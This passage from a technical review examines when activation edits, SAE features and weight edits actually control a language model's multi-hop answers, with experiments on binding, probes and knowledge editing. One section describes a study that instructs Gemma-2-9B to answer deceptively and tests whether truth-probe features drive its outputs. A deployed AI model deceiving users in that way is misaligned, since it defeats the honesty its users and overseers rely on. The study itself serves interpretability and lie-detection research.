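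This task has two hops, from Bob to Thailand and from Thailand to Bangkok, although the intermediate entity appears in the prompt. The results suggest editing the intermediate entity at the country's token, before the question's tokens attend to it. The country's position in the text matters much less. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the positional encoding to make the two countries appear swapped, the answers barely changed. But they replaced the activations at every layer of the country's token, so their results don't show that changing one layer would be enough. For names, they also had to replace the activations at the next token, which held some of the binding information.

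With longer lists, retrieval is more complicated. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine three signals to find an item. In one example, the prompt lists what four people love: Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea. It then asks what Tim loves. A second prompt lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. Copying the whole vector at the last token from the second prompt into the first can lead to different answers, depending on which signal dominates:

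| Signal | What it carries over | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The answer is in the second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The question is about Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

In Gemma-2-2b-it, the last token carried these signals in layers 16 to 18. With 20 groups of items in the prompt, the positional signal almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle it explained only about 20% of the answers, and the other two signals mattered more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the score of the item in group $i$ as a sum:

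$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i \mid i_P,\sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups to which the three signals point. The positional signal is a bell curve that also supports neighboring groups, while the other two each support a single item. The positional signal has the same weight wherever it points, but the width of its curve and the weights of the other two signals depend on where in the list each signal points. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, this formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's output distribution. The positional signal alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every item as equally likely.

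All three signals are in the vector at the last token, so an edit there can change them all. But changing one direction in that vector may not be enough. If an edit changes only the positional signal from Tim's pair to Joe's, the lexical and reflexive signals still support "tea", so the model may still give the original answer even if attention to earlier positions adds nothing.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also located the layer where retrieval happens. They used a second prompt whose answer was "cod", a word that didn't appear in the first prompt. When they copied the vector from the second prompt into the first at the last layer before retrieval, the model didn't answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to. One layer higher, the same replacement produced "cod". An edit below this boundary changes what the model looks up, while an edit above it inserts the result. Choosing the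 layer with the highest success rate could therefore put the edit on the wrong side of the boundary.

When a prompt describes a changing situation, the model may not keep a running record of it that an edit could overwrite. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested for such a record with prompts that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them, then ask what one box contains. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token detected whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was 50%). But probes for the locations of all the mentioned objects, whichever box the question was about, were less than 30% accurate (chance was about 12%).

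The model doesn't seem to update the queried box step by step through the layers. If it did, the box's earlier contents should become readable in lower layers than its final contents, and they didn't. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once it identifies the queried box. Before that, no single cell seems to hold the current contents of a box. An edit can change either the phrase that describes one event or the last token after the information has arrived there.

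The removal commands show that the choice of token matters in such a phrase. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", a probe could detect the jar's removal at both "jar" and the box number. Tang and colleagues erased this information from one token at a time, in one layer. Erasing it at "jar" in the lower layers made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at the box number did not.

The model therefore seems to mark the object as removed without using the box it came from. If so, when a prompt says to remove a hat from Box 0 but the hat is in Box 3, the model should wrongly treat the hat as gone from Box 3. CodeLlama-13B did this in 84% of test prompts, and erasing the mark at "hat" fixed 66% of those mistakes at the best layer. Erasing it fixed only 24% of the mistakes when the prompt removed an object and then put it into another box. In those prompts, the model also has to work out which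 event came last, and this edit doesn't change that.

### The bottleneck condition

These cases suggest that an edit at one position is enough when that position is a bottleneck, meaning that most of the support for the original answer passes through it. The edit also has to come after the relevant content has gathered there and before the model has used it. In the voting example, a perfect swap works if the edited position has more than half of the weight ($a_S > 1/2$). But the edit still has to contain the right content, as Roy and colleagues' failure in the final layer shows.

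The condition explains nothing if the only evidence for a bottleneck is that the edit worked. One has to find the bottleneck first with a different test, such as replacing the whole vector on a separate set of prompts. The gold target in *Legible Failures* serves as a similar test, but it changes only one direction and so may underestimate the cell's effect.

Task vectors work in prompts without examples, and how well back-patching works depends on which layers are chosen. Both findings are consistent with the condition.

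The last token is a good place to edit in binding tasks, but swapping the state there rarely worked in Zahedi and colleagues' experiment with the Dallas prompt. Word order may explain the difference. The Dallas prompt mentions "capital" and "state" before "Dallas", so the model may look up Austin at the "Dallas" position and send the answer to the last token. The copy of Texas at the last token would then have little effect. In a binding task, the question comes after the list, so the model can't look up the answer until it reaches the question.

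Reversing the order would test this explanation. In "Dallas is in a state whose capital is", the word "capital" comes after "Dallas", so the model has to look up Austin at a later position. If the explanation is right, swapping Texas for California at the last token should work much better in this prompt, provided the edit comes before the lookup.

### A chain where the bottleneck disappears

Longer chains are a harder test. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on programs containing lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q". Each program has 17 lines, including irrelevant assignments, and ends with a query for the value of one variable. Finding that value takes one to four hops, and the model learned to do so with over 99.9% accuracy.

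They then ran a copy of each program with a different starting number and replaced the vector in one cell at a time with its counterpart from the copy. A replacement succeeded if the model then answered with the new number. In many two-hop and three-hop programs, the cells where this worked moved along the chain, from the right-hand sides of successive assignments in roughly layers 6 to 9 to the queried variable around layer 10. Each position controlled the answer for only a few layers, as the condition predicts.

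A much smaller edit at the right-hand sides of the assignments also worked. Wu and colleagues swapped only the 10 directions, out of 512 dimensions, that best predicted the number, and this succeeded 92% of the time.

When a program's starting number was on the first line, the model often copied it to the final colon by layer 1, a shortcut it had learned early in training. For those programs, the bottleneck was at the colon, and edits along the chain came too late.

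The four-hop programs fit the condition less well. The model answered them correctly, but replacements stopped changing the answer after the second link in the chain. If the model follows the chain one step at a time, the third and fourth links should also control the answer. The number may have spread over several positions by then, with no single one carrying enough of it, or it may have traveled through tokens that Wu and colleagues didn't test. Both explanations are compatible with the condition, so this result can't confirm it. Replacing the third and fourth links together would help distinguish them. This should change the answer to the new number if the two links share it, and have little effect if it travels elsewhere.

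## Why can a feature be readable and still not control the answer?

Researchers who report that a model "represents Texas" at some position may be making any of four claims. Each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test on the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|
| The content is decodable | A probe trained on other prompts recovers "Texas" from the vector |
| The site is necessary | Ablating it makes the model lose the answer "Austin" |
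| The edit is sufficient | Changing Texas to California makes the model answer "Sacramento" |
| The effect carries over | The same edit works on prompts that played no part in choosing it |

A toy model shows that decodability, necessity and sufficiency don't imply one another. It stores four numbers. Both $a$ and $d$ are +1 when the state is Texas and −1 when it is California, while $b$ is always 1 and $c$ is always 0. The model computes

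$$y = \max(b,0)\cdot d + 3c$$

and answers "Austin" if $y$ is positive, "Sacramento" if it is negative, and nothing if it is zero. For Dallas, $y$ is 1.

| Number | Decodable | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Yes | No | No |
| $b$ | No | Yes | No |
| $c$ | No | No | Yes |
| $d$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A probe can read the state from $a$, but $a$ doesn't appear in the formula, so changing it has no effect. Setting $b$ to zero removes the answer, but $b$ is the same for every state, and no value of $b$ can turn "Austin" into "Sacramento". Setting $c$ to −1 produces "Sacramento", but $c$ normally holds nothing, and ablating it changes nothing. Only $d$ passes the probing, ablation and editing tests.

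An edit that changes the answer on one prompt may not change it on another. If $d$ were 4 in another prompt, setting $c$ to −1 would leave $y$ at 1, and the model would still answer "Austin".

No probe could tell $a$ from $d$, because they have the same value on every prompt. This illustrates what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the causal hierarchy. Its lowest level covers associations, such as which activations occur with which answers. The next level covers interventions, or what happens when an activation is set to a chosen value. The highest covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Data from a lower level can't settle a question at a higher one without assumptions about the mechanism. A probe's accuracy, however high, is an association, so it can't establish necessity or sufficiency.

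Counterfactuals are easier to test in transformers than in patients or economies, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation vector changed and everything else equal. The result shows how changing that vector affects the output. It shows the effect of replacing Texas with California only if the edit made that replacement and did nothing else, and that assumption often fails.

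### Reading one direction and using another

In a real network, $a$ and $d$ could be parts of the same vector. Suppose the vector encodes the state $s$ along two directions at right angles:

$$h = s\,u_1 + s\,u_2 + \text{other content}$$

A probe can read $s$ along the direction $u_1$ while the later layers read it along $u_2$. The two readings agree on every ordinary prompt. An edit along $u_1$ then changes the probe's output from Texas to California but leaves the answer at "Austin".

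SAE features add another possible mismatch, because researchers label a feature by its activity, which depends on the encoder matrix $W_e$, but edit along a column of the decoder matrix $W_d$. Ordinary SAE training doesn't reward either matrix for finding the directions that later layers use. A clean match between concept and feature, like the perfect slot binding in *AlignSAE*, is therefore weak evidence that editing the feature will control the answer.

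Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this mismatch in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False", and took a probe that reads truth from its activations. They then ranked 16,384 SAE features at layer 20 in two ways. One ranking used the alignment between a feature's direction $d_i$ and the probe's weights $w$. The other used the average effect of a tiny change in the feature's activity $f_i$ on the model's answer:

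$$\text{probe score}_i = |w\cdot d_i|, \qquad \text{model score}_i = \operatorname{mean}\left|\frac{\partial\,(\text{logit}_{\text{True}} - \text{logit}_{\text{False}})}{\partial f_i}\right|$$

The two rankings share 12 of their top 100 features, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. But the other 88 features in the probe's top 100 rank lower for the model.

Ablating 16 features that appeared on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it for 27%. Ablating an equally large set found only on the probe's list changed the answer for 6%, and ablating a random set changed it for 1%. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's own output, which moved by 24% when they were ablated, compared with 5% for the shared features.

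The model's ranking already estimates each feature's effect on the answer, so the features it selects are expected to have more effect. The low rate for the probe-only features is more informative. But when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with rates of 12.2% for the model's features and 8.5% for the probe-only features.

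These changed answers also aren't redirections like the one in the Dallas swap. With only two possible answers, any change gives the other one. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", which suggests that the ablation just removed support for "True".

### Several tests on the same attention heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied several tests to the same attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions covered arithmetic, number comparisons, digit properties such as odd or even, dates, and clock times.

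To test necessity, Quirke looked for heads whose removal did more damage to one kind of question than to the others. A simple classifier then identified the kind of question from the heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy. The next test removed a head and restored its original output at the prompt's positions, to measure how much of the damage this repaired. The test only restores what the model had computed for that prompt, so repair doesn't establish sufficiency.

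To pass the transfer test, a head's output had to redirect the model. For example, Quirke copied a head's output from an addition problem into a matched subtraction problem, and the transfer succeeded if the model then added. The table shows the main results, with heads named by layer and number. Quirke counts every row as passing the necessity and decodability tests.

| Model | Questions | Heads | Damage repaired | Change in the other prompt's answer (log probability) |
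|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic | L23H12 | 2% | Not applicable |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Clock times | L0H0 | 82% | No more than in controls |
| Llama-3-8B | Digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B | Comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | Comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral-7B | Dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral-7B | Dates | Best five | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral-7B | Comparisons | L8H1 | 95% | No more than in controls |
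| Mistral-7B | Comparisons | Best five | 83% | No more than in controls |

In eight of the nine rows, restoring the output at the prompt's positions repaired most of the damage, but the computation didn't transfer in any of those eight. The arithmetic head acted while the model was producing the answer, so it didn't qualify for the transfer test.

Copying the clock-time head's output into another prompt brought over general content from the source prompt, and nothing specific to addition. When the source was an addition prompt, the copy raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.21, which more than triples the probability. This would have looked like a success without a control, in which a source prompt that asked for the same computation as the receiving prompt raised the log probability of its own answer by 1.34.

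Decodability in this table means that a classifier recovered the kind of question, but a transfer also needs the particular operation. From the Mistral date head, a classifier could tell the types of date question apart (mainly "before" and "after") only 56% of the time. From the Mistral comparison head, it identified the requested comparison 4% of the time. The operation was barely readable from these two heads, so they can hardly count as examples of an operation that is readable but unusable.

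Some of the other edits may have failed because each replaced only one or five heads, while every other head and MLP still processed the original instruction. Quirke's checks of the method fit this explanation. Adding a task vector to a prompt that left the task open raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same vector never worked when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a two-layer toy transformer, an edit overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. However, only one of three training runs produced a model that stored the instruction compactly enough for this test.

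Quirke ran the full transfer test in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. The results show that necessity, readability and repair don't guarantee transfer, but they can't rule out a transferable representation elsewhere in these models.

The experiment closest to multi-hop reasoning used problems such as $(a \pm b)\times c$, where the result in parentheses is the intermediate value. In Qwen, the residual stream clearly encoded whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. Quirke added the direction for the opposite operation while the model generated its answer, but none of the 32 trials either way produced the answer for that operation. The same was true for problems of the form $(a \pm b)+c$.

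With 32 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%. Quirke also edited the layer where the two operations were easiest to tell apart, but an edit there may not be able to change the operation. The experiment had no positive control for that layer, and in one direction the edit hardly affected the output.

### A concept can control one task and not another

An edit can change how a model uses a concept in one task but not in another. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for example, swapping a passage's language changed a flexible inference and the model's reports of the language. It did not change the model's continuation of the text or its detection of anomalies, although the J-lens showed "Spanish" in all four tasks.

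Being able to read "Spanish" from the model therefore doesn't show which of these tasks depend on that representation. Continuing a Spanish text may rely more on the grammar and vocabulary of the preceding words than on a separate representation of the language's name. Similarly, when the researchers suppress J-lens directions more generally, the model still writes fluently and makes many automatic inferences, but it struggles with more complex internal reasoning.

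A claim that an edit is sufficient to change the model's answer should therefore name the task. An edit that makes the model treat Dallas as being in a different state when asked for the state's capital may not change its answer when asked for the local time.

### SAE features for reasoning

Several research groups have looked for SAE features that represent reasoning, usually by selecting features that are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested what such features respond to. They took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into text that contained no reasoning.

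This noticeably activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For up to 20 of the remaining features in each combination, a language model wrote counterexamples. It tried to activate each feature with text that contained no reasoning, and to silence it by rephrasing a real chain of reasoning without changing the meaning. None of the 248 features tested this way met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

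The criteria are strict, and the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. A feature that fails them could still carry some information about reasoning. But if it mainly detects the phrase "Let's break down", editing it gives little control over the steps that follow.

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs may favor such phrases. They model an activation from reasoning text as a fixed cue plus a signal that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next:

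$$h = p\,v_1 + q\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, and $g$ is a random vector of typical length one, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The SAE pays a penalty of $\lambda$ times the size of each feature's activity. With a perfect dictionary, the best code moves every coordinate toward zero by $\lambda/2$ and drops those that are smaller than that. What survives of the varied part has an expected squared length of at most

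$$q^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2q}$$

For example, let $p$ and $q$ both be 1 and $\lambda$ be 0.4, so the SAE drops anything below 0.2. The cue survives at 0.8. If the varied part is spread over 400 directions, each coordinate is typically about 0.05, and less than 0.01% of that part's squared length survives. The SAE therefore keeps almost nothing but the cue, even though the cue and the reasoning were equally strong in the activation. This simplified model covers how an SAE encodes a vector but not how it trains, so it shows only a possible cause of the experimental results.

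In a small steering test on Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, Ma and colleagues strengthened three features one at a time and described the effects as minimal or harmful. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. These features clearly influence the output, but strengthening them disrupted the model's answers rather than redirecting them.

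### A good predictor with little control

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) found a clearer gap between prediction and control. They gave models questions about social customs along with a false statement about the country. One prompt placed a scene in Thailand and stated that people there generally criticize others directly, although the documented custom is to avoid direct criticism. A model resists the statement if its advice still follows the documented custom.

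In Qwen-3.5-27B, one SAE feature predicted resistance before the model had written a word. Its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 34 upward, meaning that it ranked a prompt where the model resisted above one where it didn't 83% to 87% of the time. A probe on the whole vector reached 0.91 to 0.92. Arif and colleagues then switched the feature off, or set it to a high value, at every position after the user's text:

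| Edit | Answers that resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2% |
| Feature off | 46.2% |
| Feature on | 49.5% |
| Feature on at triple strength | 49.5% |
| Random feature on | 46.0% |
| Random feature on at triple strength | 44.8% |

Switching the feature on gave at most a small gain over the random feature. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from 0 to 7 percentage points at normal strength and from 0.8 to 9 at triple strength. The edits reached the output, since they changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers. Editing too few positions is also unlikely to explain the small gain, although the positions of the false statement stayed unedited.

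A different edit changed the behavior much more. Erasing the false statement at its own positions after layer 24 raised resistance from 47.0% to 76.5%, while erasing it after layer 36 raised it only to 54.5%. The feature becomes predictive around layer 34, after the model has already taken up part of the statement's content. Arif and colleagues suggest that by then many directions carry the response and the feature only reflects it. Someone trying to change the response would therefore do better to start with the source of the false information than with the feature that best predicts the outcome.

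Features can also strongly influence a model's answers without helping to correct its errors. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examined features that HalluSAE, a method for predicting errors, selects on multiple-choice questions. Changing them moved the models' answer scores much more than changing random features did, but it didn't correct errors more reliably. They also predicted errors only slightly better than sets of random features, with an average AUROC of 0.775 against 0.761. A high prediction score can therefore reflect information available almost anywhere in the SAE.

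### Training a model to represent the intermediate entity

If a model represents the intermediate entity $e_2$ and still can't answer a two-hop question, the representation isn't enough for the second hop. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) seem to show this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on invented facts about people's spouses and birthplaces. The model learned the single facts, but without chain of thought it stayed at chance on new questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

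They then added a training objective for one cell, the last token of the phrase that describes $e_2$, after layer 10 of 32. One version rewarded the model when the logit lens read $e_2$ from that cell:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{language}} + 0.01\cdot\big(-\log p_{\text{lens}}(e_2 \mid h)\big)$$

Another version rewarded similarity between the cell's vector and the embedding of $e_2$, the vector the model starts with when it reads that name. Neither version improved two-hop answers.

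However, the experiment doesn't show that the model represented $e_2$ without using it. The added loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed high on the test questions. Balesni and colleagues describe a lens loss of 10 as close to chance, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the right name. The model had learned to produce $e_2$ in that cell for the training examples, but not to look it up for new ones. The first hop was therefore missing, at least in the form that the objective rewarded, so the test couldn't isolate the second hop.

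The objective also did nothing to make later layers use $e_2$. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a vector suited to producing a name as output may be unsuitable as the input for another lookup. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in their toy transformer. A direct test would need new questions on which a probe can recover $e_2$ but the answer is still wrong. The questions that back-patching repaired in *Hopping Too Late* are closer to that case.

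When Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 only the first fact and relied on its existing knowledge for the second, it answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly. Llama 3 can therefore combine facts internally, even though it couldn't when it had newly learned both from separate documents.

### Redirection through an unused pathway

The opposite error is to conclude from a successful swap that the model normally uses the edited direction. The toy model can show how this happens. Treat its four numbers as coordinates of one vector, and let $v$ be the direction that combines $a$, which the model never reads, with $c$, which it reads but normally leaves at zero:

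$$v = \frac{e_a + e_c}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h' = h + \big((h_{\text{other}} - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Here $e_a$ and $e_c$ are the unit vectors for the two coordinates. The amount of $v$ is +0.71 for Dallas and −0.71 for Oakland, so a probe could read the state from it perfectly. Replacing the Dallas vector's amount of $v$ with Oakland's lowers both coordinates by 1. The change in $a$ has no effect on $y$, but lowering $c$ to −1 makes $y$ equal −2, so the model answers "Sacramento".

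Even ablating $v$ changes the answer, because it sets $c$ to −0.5. The direction appears decodable, necessary and sufficient, yet the model normally uses only $b$ and $d$ to compute the answer. Pasting in Oakland's $a$ and $c$ separately reveals the problem. Neither changes the answer, because $c$ is zero in both prompts and the model doesn't read $a$.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 as an interpretability illusion. In Quirke's summary, editing a subspace can change the output through a dormant pathway that has no part in the behavior under study. Wu, Geiger, Huang and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues had found in practice to how those experiments trained and evaluated their edits.

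The toy example supports only the narrower claim that a successful swap can mislead. The risk is probably greatest when researchers train a direction to make the swap succeed, since the training rewards any route to the target answer. Directions based on derivatives can also mislead. In the toy model, such a direction would have no component along $a$ but would point three times as far along $c$ as along $d$, so a swap would work mostly through $c$. The success of the two-hop J-lens swaps doesn't by itself rule out this problem.

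Replacing the whole vector with one from a real prompt avoids this error because $c$ stays at zero, but it can't show which direction in the vector mattered. The two edits are therefore more informative together, especially if the experimenter also checks whether the smaller edit pushes any later component outside its normal range.

### Controls for a redirection claim

A claim that an edit redirects a model's reasoning needs at least these controls:

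- Report swap success separately from how often the edit changes the answer at all.
- Measure the chance rate, or how often the target appears without the edit and when the edit aims at a different target. If most of the test cities are in two states, a model that simply favors one of their capitals could score well.
- Repeat the edit with random directions of equal size. In Quirke's toy transformer, the strongest of these controls reached 33%, so a success rate of 40% there would have meant little.
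- Check that unrelated behavior survives. Arif and colleagues confirmed that about 97% of answers still followed the documented custom when the prompt stated it correctly. Checking only that the output is still "True" or "False", as Tiwari and colleagues did for coherence, is a weaker test, which they supplemented by measuring how far the model's next-word probabilities had moved.
- State every position and layer that the edit changed, and choose the direction, layer and strength on different prompts from those used for the final score.

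## What follows for steering, knowledge editing and monitoring?

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, without retraining the whole model. The edit should also change the answers to other questions that depend on that fact. If a model is edited to name Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, its answer about the prime minister's spouse should also change. *MQuAKE* (2023) tests this with multi-hop questions whose answers should change after each edit.

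Knowledge editing methods often fail on multi-hop questions. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 XL edited with a standard method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) recalled 61.5% of edited facts when asked directly, but correctly answered only 12.5% of the multi-hop questions that depended on them.

### Why the new fact doesn't reach the second hop

ROME edits one MLP layer. A matrix $W$ in that layer takes in a vector $k$, called the key, which represents a subject such as Spain, and puts out a vector with information about it. ROME makes the smallest change to $W$ that produces a new output $v^*$ for that key. In simplified form, the change and its effect on any other key $k'$ are

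$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}, \qquad \Delta W\,k' = \frac{k\cdot k'}{k\cdot k}\,(v^* - Wk)$$

The edit therefore works like steering whose strength depends on how closely the current key resembles the stored one. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the average cosine similarity between keys from original and reworded prompts in GPT-J fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. For keys of equal length, the simplified formula would deliver about 80% of the edit at layer 5 and half at layer 25.

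A two-hop question can match the stored key much less well. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of changing Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. The second question never mentions Spain, so the key for that word may never appear in the edited layer.

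To find out where the model uses Spain in such questions, they applied the logit lens to the last token in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The signal for the intermediate entity $e_2$ peaked in layers 15 to 17, and the signal for the answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. They then suppressed $e_2$ at that token. They made a list of target scores $s^*$, with the words for $e_2$ at the lowest score in the vocabulary and every other word unchanged, and looked for the change in the vector that came closest to it:

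$$\Delta h = \arg\min_{\Delta h}\ \lVert W_U(h+\Delta h) - s^*\rVert^2$$

Suppressing $e_2$ in layers 17 to 19 clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer, while suppressing an unrelated word had no significant effect. This is reasonable evidence that the model uses $e_2$ there, but the control is weak because an unrelated word probably has a low score already, so suppressing it takes a smaller edit. The experiment also disrupted the answer without redirecting it to another country's capital.

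Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the model looks up the same fact in different places. When the prompt names Spain, lower MLP layers retrieve its capital at that word, but when the model has to infer Spain, higher MLP layers retrieve the capital at the last token. Editing methods that change only the lower layers leave the second lookup unchanged.

If so, an edit should work much better when the edited fact is the first hop. They tested PMET, a later method of the same kind as ROME, and the edited model answered 64.3% of questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but only 2.9% when it was the second. The unedited model scored 50.6% and 41.7% on the same two groups, presumably for the original answers, so a difference in difficulty explains little of the gap.

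### Editing more of the model

The proposed remedy, IFMET, adds a second edit. The first edit changes lower layers, using a one-hop prompt ("The capital city of Spain is"). The second changes higher layers, using a two-hop prompt that leads to Spain through another fact, such as the country where Barcelona is located. On 3,000 MQuAKE questions, accuracy without chain of thought rose from 11.2% with PMET to 23.0% with IFMET. When the edited fact came last in the chain, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4%, and the share of old answers fell from 41.9% to 24.3%.

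A test on a smaller set removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Multi-hop accuracy | Direct recall of the edited fact |
|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| IFMET | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| Without the lower-layer edit | 23.1% | 66.6% |
| One-hop prompt for the higher layers | 17.7% | 100% |
| Two-hop prompt for lower layers instead of higher ones | 15.1% | 99.6% |

The improvement needed both the higher layers and the two-hop prompt. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues built the two-hop prompts from facts in MQuAKE, so some may closely resemble the test questions. Someone editing a deployed model wouldn't know which chains its users will ask about.

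He and colleagues tried a simpler approach, writing the same fact into several layers of GPT-J with ROME. The table shows the accuracy on two-hop questions, along with specificity, the share of related facts for which the model still prefers the original answer:

| Layers edited | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
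| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

The single-layer results support the idea that a second-hop fact must be available in higher layers. After an edit at layer 5, the model recalled 79.7% of the second-hop facts when asked directly but answered only 3.9% of the two-hop questions. After an edit at layer 20, direct recall was only 28.1%, but two-hop accuracy was higher.

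The six-layer result is weaker than it looks. Average accuracy across first-hop and second-hop edits rose from 16.1% with layer 5 alone to 31.6%, but the whole gain came from second-hop edits, where the correct answer is the entity that the edit inserted. A specificity of 17% means that the model now prefers this entity for most related subjects too, so it may often give the right answer without doing the second hop. Accuracy fell when the edited fact was the first hop, where this spillover couldn't help.

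It could also do harm, because the model often gave the new intermediate entity as its answer. He and colleagues found that, of the questions the model would have answered correctly with that entity removed from the candidates, it got 55.8% wrong when they edited six layers and 29.8% when they edited only layer 5. The model's text also became more repetitive. IFMET's gains are more convincing on this point, because it also raised accuracy for first-hop edits from 12.1% to 20.2%.

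### Editing the route as well as the fact

The equations above treat a fact as a separate pair of key and output, which *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) describes as a fundamental limit on compositional reasoning. Zhao and colleagues therefore edit attention as well as MLPs. Their method, MCircKE, first looks for the connections between components that matter for a multi-hop question. It compares the question with a version about a different subject and scores each connection $e$:

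$$\phi(e) \approx (x_e^{\text{clean}} - x_e^{\text{corrupt}})\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\partial \mathcal L(x(i/m))}{\partial x_e}$$

The first factor is the difference between what the connection carries in the two versions. The second is how sensitive the loss $\mathcal L$ is to that connection, averaged over $m$ steps between the versions. MCircKE keeps the highest-scoring connections (4,000 in GPT-2 Large) and trains small additions to the weight matrices they involve, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

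On GPT-2 Large, multi-hop accuracy was 15.0% with ROME, 35.0% with CaKE and 50.4% with MCircKE. CaKE trains the model on generated multi-hop examples of the new fact. On the larger GPT-J, MCircKE led CaKE by only 3 percentage points (59.3% against 56.3%), so the benefit of mapping the connections may shrink in stronger models.

In a separate test on 1,000 cases, Zhao and colleagues trained all the MLPs in GPT-2 Large and nothing else. The model recalled 58.9% of the new facts but answered 26.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 73.2% and 67.7% for MCircKE. Training a random set of connections of the same size gave 15.1% multi-hop accuracy. Changing the components that route information therefore seems to help the model use a new fact as well as store it.

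Like IFMET, the method may benefit from knowing the question in advance, because it finds the connections using a prompt that chains the original facts. Its side effects also need closer testing. Scores on two general benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, changed by at most 0.24 percentage points, but these benchmarks probably wouldn't detect damage to related facts, which is what specificity measures. The experiments also tested only one edit at a time.

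All these accuracy figures depend on the quality of MQuAKE's questions, so it is safer to compare methods on the same questions than to trust the absolute rates. Zhong, Lu and colleagues argue in *MQuAKE-Remastered* that the field can advance only with reliable evaluations.

### How far the comparison with activation edits holds

A weight edit persists across prompts and applies wherever a matching key appears, while an activation edit changes chosen cells in a single run. The failures of ROME and PMET therefore don't support *AlignSAE*'s hypothesis that an edit fails because other positions keep their original activations. The edited matrix processes every position, but the new fact is missing from the layers that do the second hop.

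The two kinds of edit can also change different parts of the chain. Swapping Texas for California changes $e_2$ without changing the model's facts, while a second-hop weight edit changes what follows from the same $e_2$. First-hop weight edits are closer to the Dallas swap, because they make the model infer a new $e_2$ and rely on its existing knowledge for the rest.

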